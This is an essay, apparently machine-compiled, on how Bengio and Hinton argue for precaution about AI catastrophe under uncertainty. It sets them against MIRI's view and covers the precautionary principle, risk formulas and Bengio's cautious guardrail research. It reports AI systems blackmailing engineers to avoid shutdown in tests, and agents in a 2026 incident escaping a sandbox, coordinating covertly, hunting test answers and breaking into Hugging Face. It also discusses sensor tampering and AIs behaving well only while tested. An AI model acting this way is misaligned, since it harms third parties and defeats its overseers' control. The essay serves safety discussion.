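# Warning of AI catastrophe under uncertainty: Bengio's and Hinton's precautionary case, and whether it persuades

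## Two ways of warning about an AI catastrophe

Since 2023, leading computer scientists have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill a large part of humanity or permanently escape human control. These warnings take two quite different forms. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid the foundations of today's AI systems, say that nobody can reliably estimate the odds of such a catastrophe, but that governments should take strong precautions anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, say that disaster is close to certain if anybody uses present methods to build AI much more capable than people.

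Bengio and Hinton use a *hedged framing*, in which they give a wide range of probabilities for catastrophe, or admit to not knowing the odds, and argue that this uncertainty is itself a reason to act. Yudkowsky and Soares use a *high-confidence framing*, in which catastrophe is the expected result unless people abandon a specific course. Both pairs want governments to step in, but they differ partly over what is true and partly over how to talk to undecided people.

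### The people

The press calls Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun the "godfathers" of AI for their early work on deep neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting very large numbers of internal values. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize.

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, the most cited scientist alive. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to develop advanced AI that is safe by design. The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* reports that Canada and Germany jointly awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026. Hinton did his pioneering research at the University of Toronto and joined Google in 2013. The Centre for Media,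 Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) describes his later years as a campaign to convince governments, companies and citizens that his life's work might lead to human extinction. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

LeCun, who for years led AI research at Meta, Facebook's parent company, is the sceptic among the three and has dismissed fears of an AI takeover. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) summarises a July 2025 interview in which Hinton rejected LeCun's more optimistic view and pointed to language models that had tried to blackmail engineers to prevent a shutdown. The models did this in staged tests. Credentials do little to settle the disagreement, since men on both sides won the same prize.

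Yudkowsky is self-taught and comes from outside the universities. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation that became MIRI, and he has written about the dangers of superhuman AI for more than two decades. Soares, a former software engineer, is MIRI's president. MIRI spent years on mathematical research into how to make powerful AI follow its makers' intentions, then lost hope that the work would succeed in time and turned to persuading the public and governments. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis.

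### How Bengio and Hinton came to speak out

Neither Bengio nor Hinton held these fears for most of his career. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book. He understood Russell's argument that people might lose control of superhuman machines, but he went on with his work much as before because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries off and the systems in his own laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat.

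OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more struck by how well it handled language. When GPT-4 followed, he saw clear progress in reasoning as well, although he thought it likely that the underlying design was much the same, with more computing power and more or better data. He had also spent over two years on a training method that might supply the deliberate reasoning such models lacked. If scale alone had brought them this far, and some laboratory perhaps already had the missing piece, he had to revise his old estimates.

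In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, Bengio writes that he had expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years and now expects it in 5 to 20, which he calls a 95% confidence interval. In the essay, he gives the same 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence, but for human-level AI. The difference in terms matters less than it seems, because Bengio accepts Hinton's argument that human-level AI would lead straight to superhuman AI. Computers can pass on what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than human speech, which carries about 39 bits a second. The difference between 90% and 95% is a reminder that these ranges are a scientist's judgement and were not calculated from data.

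In the spring of 2023 Bengio signed an open letter to call for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He read more AI safety research and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

Hinton's turn was more public. At the beginning of May 2023 he announced that he had left Google. Fortune (2023) reported that he told *MIT Technology Review* he wanted to talk about AI safety without worrying about the effect on Google's business, and could not do so while the company paid him. The newsletter Ben's Bites quoted the *Review*'s profile of him, in which he said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether these machines would become more intelligent than people. His warnings acknowledged uncertainty from the start. Later that year he told the television programme *60 Minutes* that he could see no path that guaranteed safety and that the world was entering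 "a period of great uncertainty", words that Fortune (2024) repeated when he won the Nobel Prize.

### Terms

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting collapse of human institutions, with extinction as the extreme case. *Existential risk* is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control over its future. Speakers do not always use the terms this way. Bengio counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic, so a probability of catastrophe in his sense covers much more than extinction.

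*Loss of control* means that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, and people cannot correct or stop them. It differs from misuse, in which a person directs a capable system to do harm. Hinton spoke of misuse by "bad actors" in his first interviews after leaving Google, and Bengio lists carelessness, malice and loss of control together. MIRI's case is almost entirely about loss of control.

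*Superintelligence* is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) summarises an October 2026 interview with the *Guardian* in which Hinton complained that the word had had a precise technical meaning for at least twenty years and that Donald Trump was using it without understanding it. Bengio's own term, "superhuman", is less demanding and means better than people at a vast array of tasks. He thinks an AI could be a threat without being even superhuman, since a virus has virtually no intelligence and could still destroy humanity.

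A *stated probability*, often called p(doom) in the field, is the number a person gives for an AI catastrophe. It is always a judgement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The doubt around it is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of knowledge, unlike the chance in rolling a fair die, which remains however much one knows about the die. Knowledge can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but Bengio argues in his essay that we have no past experience of machines more capable than people to learn from, and that it is too dangerous to wait for irreversible damage to provide it.

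The *precautionary principle* is the rule that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing serious or irreversible harm. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at the 1992 Earth Summit. It says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. The principle does not specify how likely a threat must be before it counts, or how much a measure may cost beyond being "cost-effective", and people who apply it to AI disagree about both.

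### The Hugging Face incident

Until 2026, most warnings about loss of control referred to laboratory tests and possible future events. That July, AI agents, programs that carry out long series of actions on their own, got out of a test at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July and published a chronology in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on 26 August.

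OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had relaxed some of the usual safeguards to see their full ability. It had designed the test environment to keep the agents off the internet and, in most settings, apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. They shared findings on an improvised message board and searched for the answers to the test. By 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, from which they took a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day.

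No person had directed the attack, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Infobae reports that some people see it as a sign of worse to come, while others accuse the alarmed of reading human traits into systems that merely follow instructions. The facts partly support each side. The agents coordinated to act against their makers' intentions, which meets half the definition of loss of control. But they were seeking a test score, and people stopped them after noticing what they were doing.

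OpenAI also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. They produced a 91-page analysis, but according to Fortune (2026) OpenAI limited the request to the events of 7 to 13 July. Agents had first left messages for one another during training in May, and they kept attacking OpenAI's internal network until 19 July, so the public depends mostly on the company's own account of what happened before and after those dates.

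Bengio and Hinton have both drawn on the incident since. Bengio told the news agency AFP in September that people like him had long expected this, The Straits Times reports. Hinton likened it to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in a later *Guardian* interview, which Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* summarises. He expected a "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027, perhaps an attack that blacks out a power grid or paralyses the financial system for a week. He denied being a pessimist and said that AI could still bring a wonderful future. He hedged much less about this nearer, survivable disaster than he does about extinction.

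### Probability, confidence and demand

Listeners often confuse three things in such a warning: the probability the speaker gives, how sure the speaker is of that number, and how strong an action the speaker demands.

A probability is different from the confidence someone has in it. If an urn holds a hundred balls, ten of them red, a person who has counted them is sure that the chance of drawing a red one is 10%. A person who has never looked inside may also say 10%, if pressed, based on a few hints. The two estimates are equally useful for a single bet, but if somebody draws a red ball and puts it back, only the person who guessed has a good reason to revise the estimate. Bengio's FAQ allows for this difference by inviting readers to give a whole distribution, not just a single value, for the probability of each step that could lead to catastrophe.

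Arguing from a probability of catastrophe to a policy requires further premises about how bad the catastrophe would be, whether anyone could recover from it, and what people would have to give up to prevent it. Two people who both put the probability at 10% can therefore want opposite policies.

Hinton's statements in the autumn of 2026 show that someone can put a number on the risk of AI catastrophe, have little confidence in that number, and still have a reason to give it. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next few decades at 10 to 20%. In September, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him about the estimate of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic and who put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Hinton thought 10% was not unreasonable but added that nobody knew how to produce a sensible estimate,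 according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, then attacked the 10 to 20% figure as unscientific. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton answered in October that he was not predicting anything specific. He said in the same interview that he gave numbers to convey that the risk is serious, though nobody knows how serious.

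Hinton showed no such reserve about the need for action. He said that a person who heard that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing would not get on it, and that if AI takes over there is no second chance. He had already repeated his call for global regulation on *Newsnight*. On the day the October interview ran, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in an open letter calling for an international body that would record every containment failure and set containment standards for AI models able to hack.

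This demand is firm, but the October signatories could have asked for more. They asked for standards and records, whereas the bus comparison, taken literally, implies that the bus should stay in the depot. Yudkowsky and Soares do go that far, calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Huang considers Hinton's number baseless, but in the interview where he attacked it, as Constantin notes, he also said that AI laboratories that lack control should not ship.

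Yudkowsky and Soares assign catastrophe a high probability, hold that estimate firmly and demand drastic action. These positions support one another, which makes their message easy to follow. Hinton's is harder to follow, because people who hear him say "nobody knows" about the odds may think he is also unsure about the remedy. Bengio objects in principle to expressing certainty of doom. In his 2023 essay he wrote that it is incompatible with an open-minded weighing of the views that fit the facts, and he said the same of ridiculing the danger as science fiction.

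### Which warning persuades

A warning can be honest about the odds and still persuade no one. Hedging might win over listeners who would dismiss a prediction of certain doom, but it might equally give ministers a reason to wait for better evidence. It might even do both, so that more people become concerned but fewer treat the matter as urgent. Did Bengio and Hinton's hedged warning persuade more people, or did it weaken the call to act?

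Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters give indirect evidence of which warning persuades people, since they show which framing is closer to the range of informed opinion. Controlled experiments test the effect of wording more directly by showing different messages to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. Organisers of some public debates and talks poll the audience before and after, which measures the effect of real speakers, though only on people who chose to attend. Opinion polls and press coverage record wider shifts, but a speaker's influence on them is hard to separate from that of events such as the Hugging Face break-in. All four men are trying to change the decisions of governments and legislatures, which have so many causes that it is difficult to assign credit for them.

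## Bengio's argument from uncertainty to precaution

Anyone who warns of a catastrophe without knowing its odds has to explain why the uncertainty calls for action now, since a listener could just as easily conclude that governments should wait and find out more. Bengio has explained this twice, both times in reply to sceptics. He wrote the FAQ in June 2023 partly for himself, because he would have liked somebody to convince him that there was no need to worry. A year later, after many public debates, many of them with LeCun, he explained why nobody had convinced him in the essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*.

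### The burden of proof

Bengio starts from the claim that nobody can honestly rule out superhuman AI arriving soon. Someone who thinks a long wait is more likely than not can still accept this. ChatGPT surprised most AI researchers, including him. Progress may continue at the same pace or stall, and he sees no basis for being sure of either. He adds that if an AI matched the best humans at AI research alone, its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies day and night, and the step from human-level to superhuman systems might take only months.

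Bengio next claims that nobody knows how to make such a system do what its developers intend. Suppose they give an AI a goal and a rule, written in ordinary language, about what it must not do. If the two conflict, the AI will look for the best available compromise, which is likely to be a reading that follows the letter of the rule but defeats its purpose. Companies' lawyers do the same with the law, and legislators respond by closing the loopholes one after another. Bengio doubts that people would get many such rounds against a system smarter than any legal team. Two years after he wrote this, the agents that broke into Hugging Face for a test score behaved in a roughly similar way. He also notes that a person could simply give an AI the goal of preserving itself, so even a perfect method of control would not be enough.

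The possible loss has no obvious upper limit, because extinction would also end everything that people might have done afterwards. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) gives the general rule that the more disastrous a potential failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks that well-qualified commentators on AI often forget this.

Finally, Bengio observes that laws, regulators and treaties take many years, if not decades, to put in place. Policymakers therefore face an *evidence dilemma*, a choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. He argues that because preparation is slow, uncertainty about when superhuman AI will arrive makes that preparation more urgent.

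Bengio concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who see no danger. He wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about", and finds that most of the reassuring arguments he hears fall far short. Many are intuitions of people who feel certain but offer no chain of reasoning.

Bengio has to show only that a disaster is plausible, which leaves sceptics the heavier burden of showing that it is not. Even if LeCun is right that present methods will probably never lead to superhuman AI, that does not refute Bengio, because "probably" is too weak an assurance of safety when the stakes are this high. Critics therefore do best to challenge the precautionary rule itself, as most of the objections below do.

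The argument also leaves open which precautions to take. Bengio writes that if all countries and companies could coordinate perfectly, humanity could "just" apply the precautionary principle and avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrolled human-level AI. That would come close to the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI want. Bengio does not expect such coordination, because humanity is billions of minds with their own interests, so he asks for safety research, regulation and treaties. His demands seem to differ from MIRI's in good part because of what he thinks governments can agree on.

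### "Unlikely" and "uncertain"

A sceptic in the FAQ argues that policymakers should basically ignore extinction scenarios because they are far off, extremely uncertain and impossible to model. Bengio agrees that uncertainty should count, and says this is one reason he cares so much about the harm AI already does. But he replies that the size of the harm matters too, and that "uncertain" does not mean "unlikely". When a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, he thinks the right response is to work on the details rather than dismiss it.

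Bengio thinks AI catastrophe is like an unexplained lump, which a doctor tests because it might be dangerous, even if the doctor has no idea of the odds. We don't need to research a lottery ticket in the same way, because we already know it is unlikely to win.

Economists call the doctor's position Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) suggests that AI may involve this kind of uncertainty, and he borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist, if pressed, would give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Sunstein also allows for *bounded* uncertainty, where people know only that a probability lies within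 some range. A narrow range is close to ordinary risk, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from a range of 1% to 99%.

Sunstein notes that ignorance often shrinks with time, which can be a good reason to wait. Until 2023, US government guidance on regulation allowed agencies to defer a decision until they had better data, though it noted that delay has drawbacks too. Bengio's answer depends on the time it takes to put laws in place and on the harm being irreversible, whereas the doctor can wait for the test result because the patient will still be there. A weak point in this distinction is that he offers no test of whether a scenario is "broadly plausible", and the rest of his argument follows once a scenario is accepted as plausible.

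### Four events and a formula

To make the disagreement more precise, Bengio breaks the question "will AI cause a catastrophe?" into four statements and invites readers to give a probability for each. All four assume that society makes no relevant changes to its structure or regulation.

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
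- **B:** given A, someone on Earth will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- **C:** given A, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself.
- **D:** even if A happens, and then B or C, existing defences will protect people from catastrophe.

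He then combines the four answers:

$$\text{risk} = P_A \times \bigl(1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\bigr) \times (1-P_D)$$

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. The chance that nobody gives the AI a catastrophic task is $1-P_B$, and the chance that nobody makes it dangerously autonomous is $1-P_C$. Their product is the chance that people avoid both mistakes, and subtracting it from 1 gives the middle term. The last term is the chance that the defences fail. The formula is an approximation, as Bengio says. It treats B and C as independent, although people careless enough to make one mistake are probably careless enough to make the other.

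He does not fill in the numbers himself, so the three respondents below are invented.

| Respondent | $P_A$ | $P_B$ | $P_C$ | $P_D$ | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Pessimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 80% |

For the optimist, the middle term is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the risk is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014. The middle respondent has the same opinion of human malice and carelessness but is less sure of the defences and expects the technology sooner, which makes the risk ten times as large.

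Bengio advises people who do not know the probabilities to average the risk over the whole spread of opinion, for example from a poll of experts. The average of the three is about 32%, more than twice the middle respondent's figure. The pessimist's estimate accounts for 84% of the total. If the optimist became certain that nothing could go wrong, the average would drop by less than half a percentage point. Even in a group of nine optimists and one pessimist, it would be about 9%. Because no estimate can be below zero, an optimist's answer can lower the average far less than a pessimist's can raise it.

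The result also depends on Bengio averaging the final risks rather than the separate answers. Averaging each column of the table before applying the formula gives a lower figure, 21%, because it treats the respondents' answers as unrelated, when the person who expects the technology soonest also has the least faith in the defences.

A decision-maker has good reason to give the pessimist this much weight. If each respondent has a one in three chance of being right, there is a one in three chance that the risk really is 80%. But the average is only as reliable as the sample of people polled, and a single careless or eccentric answer can dominate it. Anyone who thinks worried people are more likely to respond to a poll about catastrophe will discount the result.

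The formula also shows that Bengio saw the danger in 2023 as coming from widespread access to superhuman AI. He remarks that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost as much. This holds if the danger comes from a great many people, each with a small and independent chance of doing something terrible. Under that assumption, the restriction would cut the middle term from 0.7 to about 0.0012, a factor of nearly 600. He was thinking of a technology within reach of any midsize company, and his statement A leaves out systems that only the richest laboratories could afford. The agents that got into Hugging Face belonged to one of those laboratories.

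The result covers ten years, assumes no new regulation, and includes catastrophes well short of extinction, so it is also not comparable with Hinton's 10 to 20%.

### Pascal's wager

Critics say that Bengio's reasoning about AI has the same flaw as Pascal's wager, which holds that people should live as though God exists because the loss from wrongly disbelieving would be infinite. Risk is usually measured as probability multiplied by loss, so if the loss is infinite, any probability above zero is enough to justify acting. People would then have to act on every frightening claim that is not strictly impossible, including the claim that slowing AI down will cause extinction.

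Bengio replies that the comparison fails because the probabilities are not tiny. The median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. Bengio also says that the argument doesn't require an infinite loss, because many finite harms would also be unacceptable. The arithmetic supports him, since a 5% chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 400 million.

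This is a good reply as long as the 5% estimate is informative. Bengio trusts it "to some extent", much as he trusts the combined long-term predictions of economists, and he says such numbers are not enough on their own to drive policy. Elsewhere in the essay he relies on them less, arguing that the stakes are so high that even a low-probability event should demand attention. At a probability of one in a million, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives, which is serious but comparable to many ordinary dangers. Price's rule avoids Pascal's conclusion as long as the loss is finite, because some probability is then low enough to ignore. Neither Price nor Bengio needs to specify that threshold if the true probability is anywhere near 5%, but a sceptic who thinks the experts are guessing has no reason to accept that it is.

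### Sunstein's objection

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Cass Sunstein (2002) objects instead that the precautionary principle also forbids the precautions it calls for. He accepts the Rio Declaration's wording, which he calls a weak version of the principle, because people sensibly buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire. He criticizes the strong version, under which any possible risk to health, safety or the environment calls for regulation, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high, and the promoter of an activity has to prove that it is safe.

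Sunstein objects that the strong version gives no guidance, not that it is too strict, because there are risks on every side. A person who took it literally could neither act nor refrain from acting. Strict testing of medicines protects some patients from bad drugs but keeps good drugs from others. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. The expense of regulation can also cause deaths, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. He cites estimates of one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million of regulatory cost.

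Like the strong version, Bengio's rule reverses the burden of proof, but like the Rio wording, it applies only to serious or irreversible harm. That limit protects him from part of the objection. On Sunstein's estimate, now more than twenty years old, of one death per $15 million in regulatory costs, regulation that cost a trillion dollars would lead to about 67,000 deaths. It would offset them if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in 120,000. Ordinary compliance costs are too small to outweigh a risk of extinction, but the loss of comparably large benefits might.

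Sunstein himself tried to rebuild the precautionary principle, beginning with catastrophic risks, in a 2012 book chapter, *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear*. This led him to consider *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. He explains it in the 2024 article with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and option B to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. If the probabilities are unknown, most people would take B. If the chance of being shot were known to be one in ten million, A might look better.

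In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, though attractive under certain conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In 2024 he adopted three more conditions from the philosopher John Rawls: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and the risky option includes outcomes that people can hardly accept. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic.

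AI plausibly meets the conditions about unknown probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. The condition about gains is harder to meet. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst case may also eliminate "miracles", and Bengio himself allows that AI might bring medical breakthroughs that double life expectancy. If the worst and best cases are both enormous and nobody knows the odds of either, following maximin means ignoring the best ones. Sunstein usually handles unknown odds by comparing the ranges of costs and benefits. A rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having whatever the probabilities are. He admits that this method fails when costs and benefits could both range from nothing to the scale of an extinction or a miracle, as in the situation Bengio describes.

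The legal website Lawfare has published the opposite view, that maximin precaution can be justified when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, and that AI is a prime example. Bengio does not go that far. He tells people who want to accelerate AI that any rational decision weighs the pros against the cons. If the same technology might double people's lives or end them, he would rather slow down and "find the cure for cancer a bit later". On this view, precaution only delays the benefits, which would satisfy or nearly satisfy Rawls's condition about gains.

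### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Postponing superhuman AI could also mean that patients die whom it would have saved. Suppose it could prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. A ten-year delay would then lead to 300 million deaths that AI could have prevented, compared with the 400 million expected deaths from a 5% risk of extinction. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut that risk by almost four percentage points. Delay is easier to justify for anyone who gives weight to future generations or doubts that AI will do so much for medicine, and harder for anyone who doubts that the extra time would make AI much safer. Bengio's argument shows that the danger deserves a response, but not how much any given response would reduce it, and a decision about delay depends on that.

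Critics of precaution also fear what governments would do with the powers it gives them. A questioner in the FAQ imagines an authoritarian state that puts a camera around everybody's neck to make sure nobody builds a dangerous AI. Bengio agrees that people must prevent this. He argues that a state without checks on its rulers is more likely to make catastrophic mistakes with AI, so protecting democracy also reduces the risk of extinction. Some of his own proposals are strict, however. He would ban AI systems that pass themselves off as people and require users to register in person for any internet account that lets them act online.

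The only systems he would restrict access to are superhuman ones that nobody has shown to be safe. He compares them with nuclear material and would ideally leave them to neutral international organisations, something like a combination of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Committees, not individuals, would make the important decisions. He recognises that this would concentrate a lot of power, but argues in the 2024 essay that the enormous cost of training the most advanced models will leave them in few hands anyway. As a remedy, he favours requiring the organisations that build them to have boards representing many interests and to give trustworthy outside researchers supervised access to the code.

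A popular alternative is to publish the most advanced models so that good people with AI outnumber bad ones. Bengio, who has spent his career in open science, says the question is painful for him. He thinks openness still does more good than harm with the systems of 2024, but he would not publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and developers cannot recall a model after release. He also does not believe that having more defenders than attackers would decide the outcome. An attacker can prepare a pathogen in secret and release it everywhere at once, leaving defenders struggling to find a cure. Human armies mostly avoid such weapons because the disease could infect their own side, but an AI would not face that risk.

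Competition between the United States and China makes this harder. Bengio prefers democracies and fears an autocratic world government built on AI, but he says that if people lose control of a superintelligence, it will not matter whose political system was better. He places some hope in treaties enforced through the chips that train the largest models, since only a few companies make them, but he concedes that cheaper training methods could defeat such controls. He also worries that politicians will treat a rival's supremacy as the real danger, because wars are familiar and loss of control sounds speculative. If he is right, a warning that admits uncertainty is at a disadvantage in the debate where he most needs to persuade people.

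Other critics have asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because it draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now. He replies that nobody tells climate activists to stop talking about future sea levels because of today's droughts. He says that both camps want public oversight and that their quarrel mostly helps the companies that do not want it.

### Caution as a design rule

In his technical research, Bengio applies much the same reasoning to the decisions of a single machine. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a February 2024 post, he explains that the usual training methods tend to settle on one explanation that fits the data, even though many others might fit equally well. Suppose hospital records show that patients on a drug die more often. The drug may be killing them, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest patients. A system that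 has settled on either explanation will be confident in it, even if it is wrong and patients' lives are at stake.

Bengio's alternative is an AI that considers every plausible explanation and refuses any action that would cause major harm under even one of them. If the true explanation is among them and implies such harm, the AI will refuse. He compares this with a person who hesitates before doing something because they can think of a plausible way it could go horribly wrong. He calls the system a *Scientist AI* because its job is to form theories about the world and answer questions, without goals of its own. He had already written in the FAQ that people could probably build useful superhuman "oracles" if they were willing to give up the AI's ability to act.

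Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) formalize this idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They describe a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the known facts equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the member who is right may be outvoted. To guarantee that it doesn't underestimate the danger, the committee must go by whichever member predicts the most harm, because the correct prediction can't be higher than that.

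Some theories are more credible than others, so the AI gives each one a weight. The weight is proportional to the theory's initial credibility (the *prior*) multiplied by how probable the AI's later observations are if the theory is true. If two theories have equal priors and the data are ten times as probable under one of them, that theory ends up with ten times the weight of the other. This is Bayes' rule, a standard method for revising beliefs using evidence. Here is an invented example with three theories about one proposed action.

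| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 40% |

The weighted average is 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 2% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 2.6%. The cautious estimate is 40%, because the most alarming theory is still plausible. A guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 10% chance of harm would allow this action if it used the average and block it if it used the cautious estimate.

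The cautious estimate depends on which theories count as plausible. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. Theory 3 has 0.05 of a total of 1, so it stays only if α is 0.05 or less. Theory 2 has 0.25 out of 0.95, so it stays only if α is at most about 0.26. If the designer sets α at 0.1, theory 3 drops out and the cautious estimate becomes 2%, which is lower than the plain average. The average always includes a low-weight theory in proportion to its weight, whereas the cautious rule either excludes it or gives it a veto.

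Their main result for realistic conditions, in which the data may change over time, sets an upper limit on α. Let δ be the chance of failure that the designer will tolerate. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cautious estimate will never fall below the true probability of harm, at any time or for any action. For a 95% guarantee, α must be below 0.005 if the true theory's prior was 10%. If the prior was one in a million, α must be below 0.00000005, and the guardrail will have to take many far-fetched theories into account. For the simpler case of independent data from an unchanging source, they prove a bound that holds once the AI has seen enough data, but they don't specify how much is enough.

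Bengio and colleagues tried the rule on a toy problem, a set of ten slot machines. Each machine's average payout depended on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, so there were 1,024 possible theories, few enough for exact calculation. A payout above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the game, so the most rewarding choices were also the most dangerous. The AI had up to 25 turns per game, and the researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail.

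With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected nearly everything, so the AI rarely died but also rarely earned anything. With α close to 1, it rejected very little, and the AI often died. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail using the plain average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. So the experiment gives no evidence that the cautious rule beats the average in practice, at least on a problem small enough for the AI to calculate everything exactly, and the rule's advantage is its guarantee. Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, many games ended in an explosion when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm, since 25 actions in a row at 10% each would cause an explosion about 93% of the time.

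They also consider an AI that might tamper with the sensor that reports harm. As long as the sensor works, the theory "harm has occurred" and the theory "the sensor has reported harm" fit the data equally well, and a strict enough guardrail takes both into account. If the theory about real harm counts tampering as a harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the evidence starts to favour the theory about the sensor's reports, which is the wrong one.

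The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the AI considers a countable set of theories that includes the true one and gives the true one a prior above zero. Nobody yet knows how to calculate the weights for anything as complicated as the real world, how to turn an ordinary-language idea of harm into something with a probability, or how to keep the guardrail from being so cautious that it is useless. A neural network would have to approximate the weights, and an agent might learn to exploit its errors. In the February post, Bengio says the really serious danger is that the network wrongly gives almost no weight to a plausible theory. Sampling from the network will not reveal this error, because the network almost never produces that theory. He suggests feeding it every theory that people have written down, so that it would miss only what humans have also missed.

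*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on a discussion forum, makes the sharpest criticism, which is that the guarantee does not hold at all if the true theory is not on the list. Checking that the list is good enough would mean checking that the AI understands the world well enough to foresee harm, which is the problem the guarantee was meant to solve. Bengio and colleagues show that in the simpler case the weights will still converge on the theories closest to the truth, but the closest theory may be wrong about the harm in question. The note acknowledges that the paper is careful about its assumptions and treats them as work to be done.

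This rule is in some tension with the FAQ, where Bengio recommends averaging over the experts, which gives 32% for the three invented respondents. The rule for machines would take the most alarming plausible answer, 80%. A government that adopted it would have to decide which experts are plausible and then let the most pessimistic of them set policy. In the slot-machine experiment, the strictest version of the rule kept the AI alive mostly by stopping it from doing anything, which is very close to Sunstein's complaint.

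Bengio still sees a large advantage in the approach. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), he writes that current safety tests are spot checks, and that an AI might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. A guardrail would check every action when the AI proposes it. The estimates behind the guardrail would also improve as computing power grows, while most catastrophe scenarios get worse.

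### What changed between 2023 and 2026

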